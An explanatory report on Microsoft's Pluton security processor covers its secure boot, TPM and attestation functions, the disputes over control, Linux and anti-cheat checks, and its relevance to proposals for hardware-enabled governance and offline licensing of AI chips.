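# Microsoft's Pluton security processor as a precedent for governing AI chips in hardware

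## What is Pluton, and what does it do inside a PC?

Microsoft Pluton is a small security processor, isolated from a computer's main processor, that holds cryptographic keys and runs security functions. Microsoft designed it, and AMD, Intel and Qualcomm build it into the processors they make for Windows PCs. Microsoft also writes Pluton's firmware, the low-level code that runs beneath the operating system, and can update that firmware through Windows Update. The design goes back to the Xbox One console of 2013, and the first Windows laptops with Pluton appeared in 2022. Pluton is relevant to AI policy as an analogy, because some proposals would put similar components on AI chips to verify or limit how the chips are used.

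### Security functions in an ordinary laptop

When a laptop powers on, the first code to run is firmware, which is stored in a flash memory chip on the motherboard. It prepares the hardware and then starts the operating system. An attacker who alters the firmware gains a foothold beneath Windows, which antivirus software is unlikely to detect because it depends on that same firmware. Each security check on a device relies on a lower component in this way. The lowest one, whose correct behaviour all the checks depend on, is called the root of trust.

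Secure boot is a check at start-up that lets a device run only code signed by an approved party. The approved party signs the code with its private key, and the device verifies the signature with the matching public key. Code with a valid signature can still be unsafe. Suppose version 6 of some firmware has a security flaw that version 7 fixes. Version 6 still has a valid signature, so an attacker could reinstall it and exploit the flaw. Rollback protection prevents this by storing a minimum version number on the device. Once that number is 7, the device rejects version 6 even though its signature is valid.

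The Trusted Platform Module (TPM) has another job. It is a standardised security component that stores keys and keeps a tamper-resistant record of what software a computer started with. It records that software and does not block it. As the laptop starts, each piece of code computes a hash, or short digital fingerprint, of the next piece and sends it to the TPM. The TPM folds the hash into a register by a fixed rule:

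new value = SHA-256(old value ‖ hash of the next piece)

SHA-256 is a standard hash function, and the double bar means that the second item is joined to the end of the first. Software can add to the register but cannot write a chosen value into it, and only a restart clears it. The hash of any malware that loads early is therefore recorded before the malware can hide, and no practical computation can find a later input that returns the register to the value it would have had without the malware.

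Windows relies on the TPM for BitLocker, which encrypts the drive, and for Windows Hello, which signs users in by face, fingerprint or PIN. With BitLocker, the TPM protects a key that unlocks the drive and releases it only if the start-up record has the expected values. The same record also allows remote attestation, in which a device sends a distant party a signed report to prove what hardware and software it is running.

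### The exposed wires between processor and TPM

In many PCs the TPM has been a separate chip on the motherboard that exchanges data with the main processor over a bus, a set of shared electrical connections. A thief with a stolen laptop can open the case, attach a probe to the bus and read the data, including the key that unlocks the drive. Microsoft cited this attack as a reason for Pluton when it announced the PC version on 17 November 2020. Pluton is on the same piece of silicon as the main processor, so a thief has no exposed bus to probe. Microsoft's other reason was that security firmware came from many suppliers and often reached PCs late.

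The first argument is a good one against separate TPM chips, but many PCs no longer had one. Matthew Garrett, a security developer who blogs as mjg59 (2022), pointed out that Intel and AMD already offered firmware TPMs, which run the TPM's code on a processor inside the chipset or the main chip (Intel's Management Engine or AMD's Platform Security Processor). Garrett saw one difference when Pluton acts as a TPM, which is that its code runs on hardware reserved for it, while a firmware TPM shares its processor with other code. This improves isolation, but by less than the announcement's comparison with separate chips suggests.

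### From the Xbox One to Windows PCs

Microsoft and AMD first used the Pluton design in the Xbox One. A console maker has reason to protect the machine from its own buyer, who may want to run copied games, and Microsoft says the design guards against physical attacks and keeps keys from being discovered. Microsoft then used Pluton in Azure Sphere, its platform for small internet-connected devices, where it sits inside a microcontroller such as MediaTek's MT3620. Microsoft offered Pluton royalty-free to any manufacturer willing to make an Azure Sphere chip, according to *Secure silicon*, the company's account of that version.

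Microsoft announced Pluton in 2020 with AMD, Intel and Qualcomm. Microsoft's *CES 2022* (2022) presented the first PCs with Pluton, Lenovo's ThinkPad Z13 and Z16 with AMD Ryzen 6000 processors, at the CES trade show in January 2022. Manufacturers could set Pluton up as the TPM, use it for other security tasks or ship it switched off. In 2024 Microsoft turned it on by default on Copilot+ PCs, its line of laptops with hardware for running AI models.

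Pluton also received new firmware that year. Nazmus Sakib of Microsoft explained in *Understanding the Microsoft Pluton security processor* (2025) that about 70% of the vulnerabilities Microsoft catalogued were memory-safety errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not touch. Microsoft therefore rebuilt Pluton's firmware on Tock, a small open-source operating system written in the programming language Rust, which prevents most such errors. Pluton's TPM functions run as an application on Tock. AMD's Ryzen AI chips and Intel's Core Ultra Series 2 were the first to receive the new firmware.

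### The hardware

Pluton has its own microcontroller core, read-only memory (ROM) and working memory, as well as a random number generator and circuits that speed up hashing, encryption and signature operations. The main processor's cores can reach it only through one dedicated interface, and its secrets never enter main memory, so attacks that observe the main processor's caches cannot steal them. According to Sakib, the unit that restricts other devices' access to main memory also restricts Pluton's.

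The most precise public description covers the first PC version. To sell cryptographic products to the US government, vendors submit them for validation under a standard named FIPS 140-3, and each submission includes a public security policy. Microsoft's *Pluton Security Processor ROM* (2024) is the policy for the Ryzen 6000, whose Pluton uses an Arm Cortex-R4 core. Microsoft compiled the boot code before AMD completed the chip's layout, and the code became part of the silicon, so nobody can change it afterwards. On each start it works as follows:

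1. The core begins executing the boot code in ROM.
2. The boot code tests the hashing and encryption circuits on problems with known answers. If a test fails, Pluton halts until the next reset.
3. Pluton waits for AMD's own platform processor to send a command to load firmware, along with the firmware's address and size.
4. The boot code tests its signature-checking function, copies the firmware into Pluton's memory and checks the firmware's signature against a public key that is itself fixed in the ROM.
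5. If the signature is valid, the boot code hands the core over to the firmware. If not, it reports a failure, and the platform processor can restart the machine or try a recovery copy.

This is secure boot on a very small scale, with the ROM and its public key as the root of trust. Only the holder of the matching private key can produce firmware that Pluton will run. Pluton checks the firmware's version as well as its signature, and Sakib lists rollback protection among the firmware's safeguards.

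The US National Institute of Standards and Technology validated this module on 14 November 2024. Its certificate, in NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program CMVP* (2024), gives an overall Level 2 out of four, with the caveat "interim validation" and a sunset date of 13 November 2026. The validation covers the boot ROM but not the firmware that Pluton goes on to run, which would need its own validation. The physical protection is a tamper-evident epoxy coating, which the user can inspect for scratches. The policy describes no tamper-responsive protection, which would disable the chip when somebody interferes with it. The module also has no defences against non-invasive attacks, such as measuring a chip's power use to infer its secrets. This matters little for the boot ROM, because the only key it handles is a public one. Sakib writes that the chipmakers add protections of this sort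 to their own versions, so the certificate is a poor guide to how well a finished Pluton would withstand a skilled attacker with laboratory equipment.

### Where the keys come from

A signed report from a chip can be trusted only if nobody else holds the chip's private key. Many secure chips receive their keys from a machine on the factory floor, and the machine or its operator could keep copies. Azure Sphere chips avoid this risk by generating their own keys. According to Microsoft, Pluton creates two key pairs inside the silicon during manufacture, one only for attestation and one for general use, and burns them into e-fuses, tiny circuit elements that can be set once and never reset. No software on the device, including its most trusted firmware, can read the private keys. The manufacturer sends only the public keys to Microsoft, which can then recognise every chip from the time it is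 made. An attacker could guess a key made from predictable random numbers, so Pluton's generator measures the randomness it collects and outputs nothing if the quality is too low.

Whether PC chips get their keys in the same way is undocumented. The 2020 announcement, Sakib's account and the Ryzen 6000 security policy do not describe such a factory step. The policy would not be expected to, because the boot ROM neither generates nor imports secret keys. The common ancestry makes a similar procedure plausible but does not establish it.

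Microsoft has written more about how Pluton protects keys on a PC once they exist. Its announcement introduced Secure Hardware Cryptography Key (SHACK), a feature that keeps keys inside the hardware, where even Pluton's own firmware cannot read them. An attacker who exploited a firmware bug could then misuse a key but not extract it. However, Sakib later described the firmware as using hardware key storage "if available", so the strength of the protection may vary from one chip to another.

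### Three chipmakers, three versions

Pluton always presents the same interface to Windows, but the underlying implementation differs by manufacturer. The table combines the list of supported processors in Microsoft's documentation with details from Sakib and from *Windows 11 Upgrade* (2025), a paper that Intel commissioned from the security consultancy IOActive.

| | AMD | Intel | Qualcomm |
|---|---|---|---|
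| Processors | Ryzen 6000, 7000, 8000 and 9000; Ryzen AI | Core Ultra 200V; Core Ultra Series 3; Core Series 3 | Snapdragon 8cx Gen 3; Snapdragon X |
| What runs Pluton's functions | A Pluton subsystem on the chip, beside AMD's own security processor | Intel's Partner Security Engine | Secure applications on Qualcomm's Secure Processing Unit |
| Possible TPM, chips up to 2025 | Pluton, AMD's firmware TPM or a separate chip | Intel's firmware TPM or a separate chip | Pluton or another TPM |

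A user of a Pluton PC has to trust the chipmaker as well as Microsoft. On Intel's chips, Microsoft's firmware runs on an Intel engine, and a different Intel component, Platform Trust Technology, supplies the TPM. On Qualcomm's chips, Pluton is closer to a set of programs than to a piece of hardware. Even on AMD's chips, where Pluton has its own core, AMD's platform processor issues the command that loads Pluton's firmware. AnandTech's *Microsoft Pluton Hardware Security Coming to Our CPUs* reported that the chipmakers' own security layers would remain below Pluton.

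The TPM row of the table is now partly out of date. *Microsoft Pluton 2026 silicon no longer serves as TPM on AMD* (Brink, 2026) reproduces documentation that Microsoft revised in October 2026. On AMD and Qualcomm platforms introduced from 2026 onwards, Pluton no longer acts as the TPM. That role goes to the chipmaker's firmware TPM or a separate chip, as on Intel. Older devices keep their configuration and support, and new machines still include Pluton as an isolated environment for Windows. Microsoft gave no reason for the change. *Neue Windows-Hardware* (2026), from the German news site WinFuture, lists possible reasons such as compatibility problems or a new security strategy.

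The decision returns Pluton's best-known task to the components it was supposed to improve on, which have security weaknesses of their own. A month later, Ferreira (2026), in *AMD and Winbond vulnerabilities let attackers brute-force BitLocker PINs*, reported flaws in AMD PCs that cut the time needed to guess a six-digit BitLocker PIN from 19 years to at most 20 days. Pluton's main remaining job is to store keys. Sakib had announced a key storage provider, a standard way for Windows and its applications to store keys in Pluton even when another component serves as the TPM, and Microsoft's identity and device-management teams were already adapting their software to it.

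### A laptop asks for a company file

An example from Microsoft's documentation shows how attestation works. An employer stores files in SharePoint, Microsoft's document service, and manages its laptops with Intune, another Microsoft service. It allows only managed laptops in a healthy state to open the files, which is called conditional access. This explanation assumes a laptop with a 2024 AMD chip and Pluton configured as the TPM. The signing steps below follow the protocol that Microsoft published for Azure Sphere, which works on the same principle.

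1. The laptop starts. Each stage of the start-up code adds the hash of the next stage to Pluton's registers, and Windows keeps a readable log of what each hash stands for.
2. The employee tries to open a file, and the request has to wait for a verdict on the laptop.
3. The checking service sends a nonce, a random number for a single use. Windows passes it to Pluton, and Pluton signs the nonce and the register values with its attestation key. Because the nonce is new each time, a compromised laptop cannot send in a clean report from last week.
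4. The service verifies the signature with the public key of a TPM that it recognises as genuine. It recomputes the register values from the log to make sure that nobody has edited the log, and then compares the log with the employer's rule, which might require secure boot.
5. If everything matches, the file opens. If not, the service refuses access.

Without the hardware, the service would have to rely on Windows to report its own state, and malware in control of the laptop could falsify that report.

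Attestation fails if the TPM itself has a flaw. In August 2026 the industry disclosed one that Intel researchers had found in the reference code many manufacturers use to build TPMs. According to AMD's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Reference Code Errata*, an attacker with elevated privileges on a machine could obtain a credential for a false TPM key and use that key to falsify attestations. AMD issued fixes for its firmware TPMs and for Pluton, including the Pluton in Ryzen AI 300 chips with the Rust firmware, and Microsoft's *KB5123273* delivered a security update for PCs that use Pluton as their TPM. The need for elevated privileges limits the flaw less than it would elsewhere, because attestation is meant to detect machines on which an attacker already has those privileges. The flaw is also awkward to repair, because administrators would normally use attestation to confirm that a patch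 has arrived. The *Extended VRT10-11 Guidance* (2026) from the Trusted Computing Group, which maintains the TPM standard, urges extra caution when the patch is for the TPM.

When the service refuses the file in step 5, it does so on the server, so the laptop still runs its programs, opens its local files and reaches every site that does not request attestation. As mjg59 stressed, remote attestation cannot stop people from starting whatever software they like. The TPM also needs the operating system's help to begin the process. Sakib states that Pluton does not control or intercept code on the main processor, or influence which operating system runs. BitLocker comes closest to an exception. If the TPM's configuration changes, the drive can stay locked until the owner enters a recovery key, so Microsoft advises owners to turn BitLocker off or save the key before they switch to Pluton.

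Azure Sphere uses the same design more strictly. Every piece of software on a device needs Microsoft's signature. A device that passes attestation receives a certificate that lasts about a day, and must then pass again. One that fails can connect only to Microsoft's security service to fetch an update. Pluton signs the attestation in both systems. Azure Sphere is stricter because of the rules Microsoft built around Pluton, which set what software may run, how long a certificate lasts and what a device can reach without one.

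## Who controls Pluton, and are its critics right?

Three parties share control of Pluton on a Windows PC. Microsoft writes the firmware, the PC maker decides whether Pluton is on when the machine ships, and the owner can usually change that setting or avoid Microsoft's updates by running another operating system. When the first Pluton laptops appeared in 2022, critics feared that Microsoft would use it to keep Linux off PCs, but the evidence since then is mostly against this. An older fear, that companies would use attestation to shut people out of services, has partly come true, though it concerns TPMs in general.

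### Two routes for firmware updates

A Pluton PC starts with one copy of the firmware and may then switch to another. Microsoft's documentation describes the sequence:

1. At power-on, Pluton loads the copy stored in the motherboard's flash memory.
2. As Windows starts, it checks whether Windows Update has delivered a newer version.
3. If so, Windows loads the newer version into Pluton. If not, Pluton keeps running the copy from flash.

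A UEFI capsule update replaces the copy of Pluton's firmware stored in flash memory. UEFI is the standard interface between a PC's firmware and its operating system, and a capsule is a package that the PC's firmware installs during a restart. PC makers normally prepare capsules for their own models, so these updates depend on them. Microsoft can also deliver new Pluton firmware through Windows Update without waiting for the PC maker.

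Microsoft writes the firmware for both update routes. It calls the firmware "Microsoft authorized" in its documentation, which suggests that it controls the signing key for both.

Under Linux, steps 2 and 3 do not happen. Matthew Garrett studied Pluton's Windows drivers on a Lenovo ThinkPad Z13 and concluded in *Quick update on Pluton and Linux* (mjg59, 2022) that Microsoft cannot send firmware to the chip unless the operating system passes it on. A Linux user can therefore decline Microsoft's updates, but then depends on the PC maker's capsules for security fixes.

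heise's *Microsoft security controller Pluton is also coming to Intel Core* gives a different account, in which Pluton updates itself before Windows starts and so must be able to contact Microsoft's servers on its own. If that were correct, changing the operating system would not keep Microsoft out. But it conflicts with both Microsoft's description of the process and Garrett's reading of the drivers, which are better evidence.

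Less is public about rollback protection. Sakib does not explain where Pluton stores the minimum version number, when Microsoft raises it or whether an owner can undo an unwanted update. Because there are two update routes, Microsoft may have to wait for the PC maker's capsule before it can block an old version completely. If it raised the minimum above the version in flash before then, Pluton would presumably reject that copy at the next power-on.

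Sakib attributes the move to Rust partly to the share of vulnerabilities that came from memory errors and partly to customers keeping their computers for longer, which means firmware needs updates for more years. In 2023 Microsoft extended driver and firmware support for new Surface devices from at least four years to at least six. Firmware with fewer memory errors should need fewer emergency fixes over that time. Microsoft has also published its work to make Tock run on x86 processors, but this does not make all of Pluton's firmware open.

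### Who can refuse Pluton

Microsoft let PC makers use Pluton as the TPM, use it alongside another TPM, or not use it at all. Many of them were unenthusiastic in 2022. Lenovo disabled Pluton by default on seven ThinkPad models with AMD chips, according to Thurrott's *Lenovo Will Not Enable Microsoft’s Pluton Processor by Default*. AMD said its reference start-up firmware let users turn Pluton on or off.

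Dell declined to use Pluton in business PCs because it "does not align with our hardware security approach", according to CRN's *Microsoft Pluton Is Getting Hammered By Intel vPro*. Intel left Pluton out of its 12th-generation Core processors and said its own Platform Trust Technology had offered equivalent security for years. These refusals show that Microsoft could not impose Pluton on the industry, but they are weak evidence that the privacy objections were right. Dell did not mention privacy, and Intel was selling a competing product. One reseller told CRN that customers trusted Intel more on privacy, but that most of them had never heard of Pluton.

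Microsoft strengthened its position by making Pluton the default for Copilot+ PCs, which it announced in *New Windows 11 features strengthen security to address evolving cyberthreat landscape* (2024). heise reported that Microsoft had made Pluton a condition of using the Copilot+ label, which chipmakers wanted for marketing. Manufacturers can still build Windows PCs without Pluton, but they can't use that label for them. Dell changed course too. Its Danish-language support page *Oplysninger om Pluton-sikkerhedsprocessor vises ikke i Windows-indstillinger* covers a fault in how Windows displays Pluton's details on several Dell Pro laptops.

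Whether owners can turn Pluton off depends on the PC maker. Microsoft's instructions for the early AMD and Qualcomm models let the maker decide whether to offer a setting for Pluton in the start-up menu. Where the setting exists, it does let owners disable Pluton. Garrett found that on the ThinkPad Z13, where Pluton is disabled by default, the operating system could not see the chip and Windows did not load its drivers. A hidden way to turn Pluton back on was possible in theory, but Garrett found no code for it in Windows.

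### Closed firmware from one company

The oldest objection to this kind of hardware concerns who controls it. *Can You Trust Your Computer?*, a 2002 essay by Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement, asks, "Who should your computer take its orders from?" Stallman argues that it should be the owner, and that owners cannot control proprietary software because its developer does not let anyone else study or change it. Pluton's firmware fits that description. heise reported a narrower complaint from security experts, who said that a TPM earns trust because it does only what its public standard describes, whereas Pluton has no complete public documentation. Apple and Google do not fully document their security processors either.

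In January 2022 Matthew Garrett conceded that Microsoft could write Pluton firmware that leaked the key to an encrypted drive. But he argued that Microsoft would gain nothing by this, because Windows already has the key while it is running. He said people who do not trust Microsoft should not use Windows, and that if they use another operating system, Microsoft cannot update their Pluton.

This is a good answer to the claim that Pluton gives Microsoft new power over Windows users, but it does not answer Stallman's objection, which applies to Windows as well. It is also incomplete for Linux users, because the copy of the firmware in flash is Microsoft's too. Anyone who wants to avoid Microsoft's firmware has to switch Pluton off or choose a PC without it.

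A practical reason to let one company supply the updates is that fixes can reach users without going through PC makers. Garrett recalled that TPMs from the chipmaker Infineon had generated weak encryption keys. Infineon could not send the fix to users directly, so they had to wait for their PC's maker, which might never issue one for an old model. The same problem recurred in 2025. Activision's *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat™ Update* (2025) told Call of Duty players that some versions of AMD's firmware TPM failed attestation even when the TPM was on. Those players needed new motherboard firmware, which some manufacturers had not yet released. In contrast, Microsoft itself delivered an update for Pluton PCs after the TPM flaw of August 2026.

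Central updates speed up repairs, but they also mean that one mistake can reach a great many machines. In *Microsoft's new gaming anti-cheat could ping your PC to the cloud*, Sims recalls the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that disabled millions of Windows PCs. That update was for different software, and Sakib says Microsoft releases Pluton firmware under safe deployment practices, but some risk remains.

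### Linux and the ThinkPad dispute

Garrett thought the fear of a Linux ban was misplaced, because Pluton acts only on request when it serves as the TPM. Windows could use it to check a program's signature, but Windows can do that without Pluton. If Microsoft wanted to keep other operating systems off new PCs, it could require manufacturers to stop owners from turning off secure boot or changing its trusted keys.

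Six months later, Garrett tried to start Linux from a USB stick on the same ThinkPad Z13 and failed. The cause was a secure boot setting, as OMG! Linux's *Lenovo’s New AMD ThinkPads Only Boot Windows by Default* explained. Most major versions of Linux start with code signed with a Microsoft key for third-party software, and Lenovo's firmware did not trust that key by default. Neowin's *Lenovo ThinkPad Ryzen 6000 laptops with Microsoft Pluton refuse to run Linux* attributed the failure to Pluton, which seemed to prove the critics right. But Pluton could hardly have been responsible, since Lenovo shipped the Z13 with it disabled.

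Owners could fix the problem by changing one setting in the start-up menu, without turning off secure boot. According to OMG! Linux's *Phew, You CAN Use Secure Boot Linux on New Lenovo ThinkPads*, Lenovo indicated that Microsoft had required the restrictive default. The episode therefore supports Garrett's argument better than the critics', because Microsoft made Linux harder to install through a rule for PC makers and did not need Pluton to do so. Garrett saw no security benefit in the restriction. The rule applied to Secured-core PCs, Microsoft's category for machines with extra firmware protection. All Copilot+ PCs belong to that category, so a buyer may now get both Pluton and the secure boot restriction on one laptop and confuse them.

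Windows 11's hardware requirements have caused similar confusion. According to Microsoft's *What's a Trusted Platform Module (TPM)?*, Windows 11 requires TPM 2.0. A separate chip or a firmware TPM meets the requirement, and the Dell and Intel machines of 2022 ran Windows 11 without Pluton. If an old PC cannot run Windows 11 because it lacks a TPM, the cause is Microsoft's requirement for Windows, not Pluton.

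Pluton itself did cause Linux users some trouble because it was poorly supported, but it did not stop Linux from running. Microsoft called Linux "an unsupported scenario" in 2022, and Lenovo's *Switch the security chip* manual tells owners to select the separate TPM before they install another operating system. When Garrett enabled Pluton on the Z13, the existing Linux driver did not work, because Pluton used a start command missing from the published specification. Garrett worked out the command from the Windows drivers and wrote a patch that let Linux use Pluton as a normal TPM.

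### Functions added after purchase

Garrett was less certain about what Pluton might do later. In the January 2022 post, he asked whether Pluton could read main memory directly and whether it might help decide which firmware a PC accepts. Either ability could make it harder for owners to run the software they want. Sakib answered the first question three years later in an account of Pluton's memory restrictions.

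The question about firmware remains partly open. Microsoft said in 2022 that Windows would use Pluton to communicate with a PC's other security components and report on their condition, first to the user and eventually to company administrators, who could consider the reports when granting access. According to heise, Pluton should also support secure firmware updates for other components. These plans bring Pluton closer to decisions about access and firmware, but checking or delivering an update is different from blocking an owner's choice.

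On the ThinkPad, Garrett found that Pluton appeared to Windows as two devices, the TPM and another with a simple driver that passed commands to the chip. He could find no application that used the second device, which, like the TPM, acted only on request. New functions can arrive by update, as with the key storage provider that Microsoft later announced. Only the program that owns a key, or an event such as resetting the PC, is supposed to delete that key.

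The critics are right that a buyer cannot know everything Pluton will do over its lifetime, because Microsoft can change its functions after sale. Microsoft advertises this flexibility as an advantage. The functions announced so far store keys and report on a PC's condition, so the harm is hypothetical. However, the objection has become stronger since Microsoft decided that Pluton would no longer serve as the TPM on new AMD and Qualcomm platforms. Outsiders can check the chip's TPM functions against a public standard, whereas Microsoft itself defines the functions that Pluton still performs on those machines.

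### Attestation as a condition of access

The most serious criticisms of attestation are about twenty years older than Pluton PCs. In the early 2000s, an industry alliance was developing the TPM, and Microsoft was planning Palladium, a Windows security system that would use it. Anderson (2003), in *`Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions*, argued that such PCs would be more trustworthy for software vendors and less so for their owners. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, supported some of the designs but objected to attestation. In *Trusted Computing* (2003), it warned that other parties could use attestation to enforce their policies against the owner's wishes. The EFF at the time quoted its staff technologist, Seth Schoen, as saying that helping owners defend their computers was progress, "but treating computer owners themselves as the bad guys is not".

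One reply to Anderson, *TCPA rebuttal*, compares trusted computing with encryption, which people can also use for good or bad ends. It argues that rejecting hardware that protects personal keys merely because media companies could use it to restrict copying is a mistake. This is a fair defence of the TPM's key storage, but it is less convincing for attestation, where the dispute is about who sets the conditions.

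Schoen's *Give TCPA an Owner Override* proposed a compromise that would let owners deliberately make their computers send an inaccurate attestation. Owners could still detect tampering by others, but a website could no longer use the attestation against them. The industry resisted the idea. An override would do little harm where an employer checks its own laptops, because the employer is the owner and could keep the attestations accurate, but it would make attestation useless to a game company that suspects the owner of cheating.

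For a long time the fears seemed exaggerated. Stallman at one stage called the TPM harmless in his essay because attempts to make attestation practical had failed. Garrett acknowledged in 2022 that websites could in theory refuse users because of their operating system, but gave three reasons to doubt that they would. PCs differ so much in their start-up records that a strict rule would block many legitimate users. A user could also forward the request to another computer running the approved software. And nobody had used attestation in this way, although most consumer PCs had TPMs. But in a note added to his essay, Stallman (2023) wrote that the threat had become "terrifyingly real" with version 2 of the TPM.

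Call of Duty has since made Garrett's third reason out of date. Microsoft owns the game's publisher, Activision, and the game's anti-cheat system has Microsoft's servers check whether a player's PC has an active TPM and secure boot. Under the rules in Activision's *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat™ Update* (2026), which took effect in June 2026, players whose PCs fail the check can use only one set of matches in each of two games. They cannot play against console players or people whose PCs pass, and if one PC in a group of friends fails, the whole group is restricted.

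Activision also avoided the difficulty in Garrett's first reason by requiring two security settings instead of an exact start-up record. Even so, the check excludes some honest players. Activision acknowledges that a PC may fail the check because of faulty hardware or firmware that only the manufacturer can fix. The AMD fault from September 2025 was still on Activision's list nine months later. Forwarding the request to another PC, Garrett's second reason, might help a determined cheater, but not someone who just wants to play a game on an unmodified computer.

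This harm has occurred, but it is limited. It affects access to a game, and some players think having fewer cheaters justifies the checks. The rule applies to any PC with a TPM and does not mention Pluton. Attestation is also not the main reason that Linux users cannot play such games. Sims attributes that to anti-cheat software that needs access to the kernel, the core of the operating system, and suggests that attestation could be less intrusive if it replaced such software. Still, the case shows that a large company will refuse service on the basis of attestation once the hardware is common enough, as the critics of 2003 predicted.

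Attestation could also identify people. Each TPM has one permanent endorsement key, which proves that the chip is genuine. In *A short introduction to TPMs*, mjg59 points out that if websites could see that key, they could recognise the same computer everywhere and combine what they know about its user. The standard remedy is to sign reports with separate keys, which a trusted intermediary vouches for after checking the permanent one. Websites then cannot match the separate keys with each other, but the intermediary may be able to. Sims raises a related worry about PCs that contact Microsoft's servers whenever they start. Neither author reports that Microsoft has used attestation to track people.

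## What do proposals for AI chips take from security processors like Pluton?

Proposals to govern AI chips through their hardware need much of what Pluton provides, including signed firmware, updates after sale, keys that the owner cannot read, and attestation. Some also need the ability to stop the main chip from working, which Pluton lacks. The proposals cite other devices as precedents, such as the iPhone and Intel's Management Engine, so the comparison with Pluton is an analogy.

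### Which devices the proposals cite

A hardware-enabled mechanism (HEM) is a function built into AI hardware to verify or enforce rules about its use. The idea is also called on-chip governance. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses the term broadly, to include mechanisms in network cards and switches as well as AI chips, and some that need only new firmware because the hardware already has features such as secure boot. A chip with HEMs could report how much computation a training run used, prove which other chips it was connected to, show roughly where it is, or stop when its licence runs out. Reporting mainly requires trustworthy measurements and signatures, while licensing also requires a way to stop the chip from doing work.

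The Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS) made one of the first detailed proposals, *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), which argues that much of the technology is already in wide use. The iPhone's hardware stops people from installing unauthorised apps, Google remotely checks that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres, and many multiplayer games use the TPM to prevent cheating. CNAS (2024) repeated these examples that December and called them HEMs.

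The examples support the proposals to different degrees. Google checks machines it owns, so the owner wants the check to work. A game player may want to defeat the check, but the game company enforces the result on its own servers, as Activision does with Call of Duty. The iPhone blocks its owner's instructions on the device itself, as an AI chip would have to do to enforce an export rule against its buyer.

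Other proposals cite technology more similar to Pluton. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes adding a small processor that checks how an AI chip is used. It mentions TPMs as a possible starting point and Intel's Management Engine as a related processor. Intel includes the Management Engine in many of its chips for purposes such as preventing theft and licensing chip features. The paper also notes that the Management Engine is closed-source and obfuscated, and points to open designs as alternatives. Much the same objection could be made to Pluton.

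O'Gara and colleagues add a commercial example, Intel On Demand, under which customers buy licences to unlock particular functions of a processor they already have. They also cite the Clipper chip as a warning. The US National Security Agency developed it in the 1990s with a built-in back door that let government agencies listen to calls once they had established their authority to do so. Privacy concerns and weaknesses in the technology prevented it from being widely used.

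Neither O'Gara and colleagues nor the summary of CNAS's report mentions Pluton. O'Gara and colleagues do discuss security processors in general, and caution that a processor's output is only as reliable as its input. A processor like Pluton could sign a statement that an AI chip had performed a certain number of operations, but something else would have to count them. AI chips already have performance counters, but users can reset them, so the proposals need meters that users cannot control.

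### A security module that can stop the chip

CNAS's example design puts a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module checks that the chip's firmware and software are valid and up to date. Where the rules require it, the module also checks that the chip has its own current operating licence, which the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically. If either check fails, the module blocks the chip from operating. Owners would have to install security fixes, and a smuggled chip would stop working once its licence ran out.

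The table compares this module with Pluton on a Windows PC.

| Function | Pluton | CNAS security module |
|---|---|---|
| Signed firmware | Checks its own firmware | Checks the firmware and software of the whole AI chip |
| Updates after sale | Available, but owners can avoid Microsoft's by running another operating system | Compulsory, because the chip stops without them |
| Device keys | Stores keys in hardware; no public account of how PC chips get their first keys | Needs them to tie reports to one chip |
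| Attestation | Reports start-up software when Pluton serves as the TPM | Reports the chip's state and supports claims about its AI workload |
| Power to halt the main chip | None | Central to the design |

The most useful part of Pluton for governing AI chips may be the way its Azure Sphere version handles keys. O'Gara and colleagues recommend that each AI chip generate its own key pair and that a registry hold the public keys. Microsoft's *Anatomy of a secured MCU* describes almost the same arrangement. Someone other than Microsoft would probably need to keep the registry for AI chips, but chips that generate their own keys have been in commercial use for years.

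The proposals call for attestation that goes well beyond Pluton's. A regulator could learn little from a record of start-up software about what an AI chip did during the following month. CNAS would use a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated part of a processor that protects the programs and data inside it and can sign reports about them. A developer could then prove how much computation or which dataset a training run used without handing over the data. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) cites a CNAS judgement that the TEE on Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, might not support every mechanism an ideal system needs. The paper adds that most TEEs at the time could not protect work spread across several AI chips, which is how developers train large models.

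The largest difference is that an AI chip with CNAS's module could not run without the module's approval, whereas Pluton in a Ryzen 6000 laptop waits for AMD's platform processor. Even Azure Sphere's daily certificates control only a device's access to online services, not its ability to compute.

Some AI chips already have a security device that is a better precedent than Pluton for halting a chip. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) quotes an Nvidia product brief stating that a security device on the H100 checks the GPU's firmware before letting the GPU start. The device does not check for a licence, and it acts only at start-up. But unlike Pluton, it is on an AI chip and can stop that chip from starting.

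CNAS estimated that leading firms could close the remaining gaps with 18 months to four years of technical work, most of it on protecting the hardware against physical attack. Getting the new chips into use would take longer. Petrie and Aarne estimate that changing all the leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to lose their value for the most advanced AI work. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer begins, which is a good reason to look for something that existing chips could do with new firmware.

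### Offline licensing through a firmware update

Offline licensing is a scheme in which a chip stops working once it has used up the allowance in a signed, chip-specific licence. The chip does not have to be connected to the internet, because its owner can fetch the licence on another computer. Petrie designed a minimal version that manufacturers could send to chips they have already sold. Each licence is a small file with a device ID, a licence number and an allowance measured in clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work. The regulator signs it with a private key. After secure boot, the chip works as follows:

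1. It looks in its memory for a licence and checks the regulator's signature. The device ID must match its own, the licence number must be higher than any it has used before, and the allowance must be a reasonable number.
2. If no licence passes, the chip asks for one and refuses to compute.
3. If a licence passes, the chip permanently records the licence number and adds the allowance to a meter.
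4. The meter counts down as the chip runs. When it reaches zero, the chip halts and returns to step 1.

The device ID prevents an owner from using one licence on a thousand chips, and the recorded number prevents the owner from using it twice on the same chip. Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and because the aim is only to switch chips on or off. The meter cannot distinguish training an AI model from forecasting the weather, so Petrie expects the firmware to be simpler than the cryptocurrency mining limit that Nvidia put on some graphics cards in 2021, which had to detect a particular kind of work.

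The design depends on rollback protection, because without it an owner could reinstall firmware that predates the licensing scheme. Owners of existing chips would therefore have to raise the stored minimum firmware version when they install the update, and Petrie wants them to prove through attestation that they have done so. Petrie suggests that governments could compel owners to comply or make the update a condition of buying more chips.

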